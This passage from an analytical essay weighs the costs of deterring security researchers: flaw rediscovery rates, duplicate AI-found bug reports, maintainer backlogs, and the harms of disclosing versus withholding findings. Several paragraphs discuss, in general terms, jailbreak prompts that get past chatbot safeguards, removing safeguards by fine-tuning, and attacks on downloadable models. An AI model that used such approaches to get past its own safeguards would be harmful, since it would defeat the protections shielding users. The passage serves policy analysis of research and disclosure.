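On the 2017 evidence, the invented 60% was far too high an estimate of how often someone else would find the same flaw. Even the Android rate may be too high for a company that discourages testing, because its threats can also deter the people who would have found the flaw later. Google and Mozilla, by contrast, pay for reports about their software.

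Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, approximate the chance that nobody examines a particular system. If many hackers choose their targets independently, and an average of *n* examine that system, the chance is about *e*⁻ⁿ. With an average of five, it is 0.7%. If fear reduced the average to one, it would be 37%. Deterring a few people matters little where dozens are looking, but it can leave an unpopular product with no honest testers.

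### Whether a flaw that nobody rediscovers does any harm

A low rate of rediscovery makes it more likely that a suppressed finding stays unknown, but it may also mean that attackers won't find the flaw. Ablon and Bogart suggest that rediscovery could be rare because software has so many flaws or because flaws are very hard to find. If there are many, fixing one protects users only slightly, because an attacker can use another. If they are hard to find, users are fairly safe even when a flaw isn't fixed. Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* had already questioned the value of looking for flaws, and Herr and colleagues summarise it as concluding that finding and fixing them did little good in the long run.

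The argument works only if attackers and honest researchers are about equally likely to find a flaw. Park and Park give a reason to think they aren't. In their model, hackers choose which system to examine, and closed systems are harder or legally riskier to examine than open ones. A company can make its system more open by documenting it or promising not to sue. Attackers usually gain more from a flaw than honest researchers do, because they can use it or sell it.

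Suppose two equally skilled hackers are deciding whether to examine a system. Finding a flaw would be worth 4 to the honest one and 20 to the attacker. If looking costs nothing, both will look, and each has an even chance of finding the flaw first. If looking costs 5, only the attacker will look. These numbers are invented, but Park and Park prove a similar result for many hackers and systems. They show that, under conditions they consider realistic, attackers are more likely to be first to find the flaws in a closed system.

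This result comes from a mathematical model rather than measurement, and it depends on the rewards being unequal. Park and Park drew their account of hackers' motives from Park and Thomas's interviews, so the model doesn't independently support the interview findings. It may understate the effect of legal threats, because it assigns both kinds of hacker the same cost, although criminals have less reason to care about terms of service. The model also applies much better to flaws that attackers can sell than to a chatbot's rudeness.

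### What AI bug-finding does to these rates

The 2017 studies describe a time when finding flaws was slower and the tools needed much more human effort. By 2026, anyone with a capable AI model can search a large program quickly. If several people ask similar models to examine the same code, one researcher's silence may matter much less.

Maintainers of widely used software have reported this kind of duplication. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who said that the Linux kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. He said most reports were now correct, and that every day the list received duplicates from people who had found the same bug with different tools, which had never happened before. *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, now says to treat any bug found with AI as public, because several researchers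 tend to find it at once, "often on the same day".

Other projects have also received duplicate reports. Lang (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, wrote that Red Hat was receiving duplicates from independent groups during the embargo, the period when a flaw stays secret while developers prepare a fix. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, linked duplicate reports about curl, a data-transfer program, to several people running the same tools. None of these accounts gives a duplication rate, and all concern popular projects that many people examine.

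Controlled comparisons found much less overlap. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, describes a test by the security company Echo in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai searched the same three open-source projects. Of 121 distinct potential issues, 100 came from only one model, 20 from two and one from all three. The same model can also give different results when a scan is repeated. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran identical scans five times and compared the findings with those of Snyk's own scanner. Of the 161 findings that didn't match the scanner's, 80 appeared in only one scan, though some of these may have been false alarms. Findings that did match were much more consistent, with 134 of 158 appearing in all five scans. Snyk sells the scanner, so it has an interest in showing that AI models are erratic without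 it.

Frequent duplicates and low overlap are compatible if many people are searching. If each scan has a chance *q* of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of *k* independent scans finds it is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

If each scan has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, 20 scans would find it about 88% of the time, though any two of them would rarely both find it. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether models could find real flaws that other AI systems had already discovered. The models found most of the flaws, but only when several runs were combined, and using different models helped further. The test gave the models the files that contained the flaws, which made the task easier than searching a whole program.

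Real scans aren't independent, because models tend to miss the same flaws. *PROBE* (2026) compared AI agents' findings with bugs that human maintainers had fixed. For a typical type of bug, a run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was about six times as likely to repeat a finding from another Luna run as to find one of the bugs maintainers had fixed. When all nine Luna runs found one of those fixed bugs, a different model found it 87% of the time, compared with 5% when none did.

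AI therefore probably raises *r* a great deal for some flaws and much less for others. Suppose AI tools can easily find half of the 30 findings in the example, and other people report 90% of those within a year but only 15% of the rest. About 16 findings are then late and 14 are lost. These totals are close to those in the original example, but most of the lost findings are ones that take a person's skill to discover.

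That group may shrink. Logic bugs, in which a program breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work, rarely cause the crashes and other failures that automated tools look for. But Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best.

An analysis of Anthropic's own bug-finding programme by the security company VulnCheck seems to suggest the opposite. Anthropic had marked only two of its 26,153 findings as duplicates. However, only 2,736 had reached its public ledger, so the rest had little chance of being marked. Anthropic was also using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that few outsiders could use at the time, while the duplicates on the Linux list came from people with similar tools.

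### More flaws than anyone can fix

AI may also lower *v*, the value of one more report. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, that it had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 suspected flaws. It had reported 530 flaws that it considered high or critical in severity to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. Many of the reports were recent, so more fixes were bound to follow, but VulnCheck counted only 202 fixes of any severity five months into the programme.

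*SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, found that the time between a report and a fix had not noticeably changed. Outside maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of flaws reported in bulk, and this was already true before language models. If a maintainer already has hundreds of unfixed reports, losing one more may not harm users that month.

The backlog makes the average unpublished finding less valuable, but has much less effect on the value of the best ones. Chrome's developers fixed flaws from outside reports in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026, and in only 16 to 26 days when the report listed an AI system as the finder, so a well-resourced vendor can evidently still act quickly. A researcher who has spent weeks on one dangerous flaw may also send a tested fix, which saves the maintainer much of the work.

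All these figures concern software flaws. AI evaluators usually test how a model responds to prompts, and a tool that reads source code can't replace that testing. It is also harder to tell whether two AI findings are the same. Almost endless prompts can get past a chatbot's safeguards, so losing one matters much less than losing the discovery of a general weakness, such as safeguards that fail in less common languages.

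Several teams may discover a general weakness at about the same time. Longpre and colleagues cite three studies from 2023 on removing a model's safeguards by training it further through a company's own service. If one team had given up, the other two might have reported much the same thing. But the three teams may have influenced each other, and a few published examples can't show how often separate teams find the same weakness.

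### Company teams and downloadable models

A company's staff can test its products without fearing the terms of service, and with AI tools they can find many flaws. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. The same model found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in Microsoft's collaboration software SharePoint in April 2026 alone, according to a ProPublica investigation on Techdirt's *bug hunting* page.

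These totals don't show how many of the flaws outsiders would have reported were also found by the companies. Working that out requires comparing outside reports with internal records, which Chrome's bug tracker sometimes allows. For example, Google staff found a flaw in the browser's speech recognition on 17 January 2015, and the Zero Day Initiative, which passes on researchers' findings, reported it on 5 February. Google would have known about the flaw without the outside report.

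AI developers could publish the same kind of record for weaknesses in their models. It would need to give the dates when staff first noted the weakness, when an outsider reported it, and when the product changed. A change soon after an outside report would be good evidence that the report mattered, if staff had not already started on a fix. Longpre and colleagues argue that the outside studies they cite help companies' own teams, but an outsider's published paper can't establish that the company didn't already know about the weakness.

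They also doubt that company teams are large or varied enough to represent users around the world. This seems most plausible for problems that depend on language or local knowledge. A company can hire speakers of a minor language, but it first has to realise that it needs them. Staff may also have less reason than outsiders to look for problems that would embarrass their employer.

Some deterred evaluators will study a downloadable model instead. Since they can examine such a model more closely, some of this research may be better than what they had planned. But a commercial chatbot may also have safeguards outside the model, which filter users' requests before the model receives them or block its answers afterwards. An attack that works on a downloadable model could fail against these safeguards, and testing the downloadable model would not reveal flaws in them.

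Suppose half of the 100 deterred researchers switch to downloadable models and each still have a 30% chance of a finding. They make 15 findings, and if 40% of those also apply to the closed system, the switch recovers six of the original 30. If others still report 60% of the remaining 24, the number lost falls from 12 to about 10. But checking which six apply requires running the attacks on the closed system, which is what the researchers were afraid to do.

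### Findings that a company already has

An outside report does little to speed up the repair of a flaw that a company is already fixing. But if the company knows about a flaw and has decided not to act, publication may change its mind. Park and Park quote a 2004 account of vendors that denied their products had flaws and didn't fix them until researchers began to publish routinely.

Publication also helps people outside the company. A hospital choosing between two chatbots would want to know that one gives dangerous advice in its patients' language, even if the developer found the problem months ago. Longpre and colleagues say that independent findings have informed debates over regulation, including whether downloadable models are riskier than closed ones. Regulators with only companies' own test results would have trouble knowing what the companies had left out.

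This public value can change the estimate considerably. Suppose the company already knows about 24 of the 30 findings, each new finding is worth 10 for the repair, and publishing any finding is worth 3 to users and regulators. Ignoring rediscovery, the six new findings are worth 60 for repairs, and publishing all 30 is worth 90 to the public. Counting only the repairs would miss more than half of the loss. These values are also invented. For a minor fault that a company fixes within days, the public value might be close to zero.

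### Harm from publishing and from keeping quiet

Publishing a flaw can help attackers, especially if no fix is ready. BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. Anthropic says developers need two weeks on average to fix a high- or critical-severity bug found by Mythos Preview, but users then have to install the update. An attacker who learns of a flaw on the same day as the vendor could therefore have an exploit ready before many users are safe. Publishing some findings about AI models may do more harm than good for much longer. If a method reliably makes a downloadable model give dangerous instructions, the developer can't repair the copies people already have.

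For a finding of this kind, *h* is greater than *v*, and the public is better off if the details stay private. If fear deters many such publications, it may do some good. But fear of a company's lawyers is a poor way to select which findings stay private, because it depends on how likely the company is to object. Publishing a paper that embarrasses a developer but helps no attacker may be riskier for the author than publishing a dangerous method that works on a rival's model.

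The researchers who described stockpiling to Park and Thomas knew that secrecy has its own dangers. Someone who keeps a flaw secret can later decide to sell it. Park and Park quote an honest hacker who said that 10 or 15 years ago, "I would've taken every dollar I could get." Secret flaws can also be stolen. A group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools linked to the US National Security Agency, including one that made the WannaCry computer worm possible. A private researcher's collection is likely to be much smaller, but also less well guarded.

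A researcher can avoid most of the harm from both publishing and withholding a finding by telling the vendor privately and publishing only after a fix, or by publishing the general result without the method. Under the Linux kernel's similar rules for bugs found with AI, people should report the bugs openly but keep the code that triggers them private. Little may be lost when fear stops a researcher only from publishing dangerous details, but when it also stops them from contacting the vendor, users remain exposed to a flaw that the vendor could have fixed.
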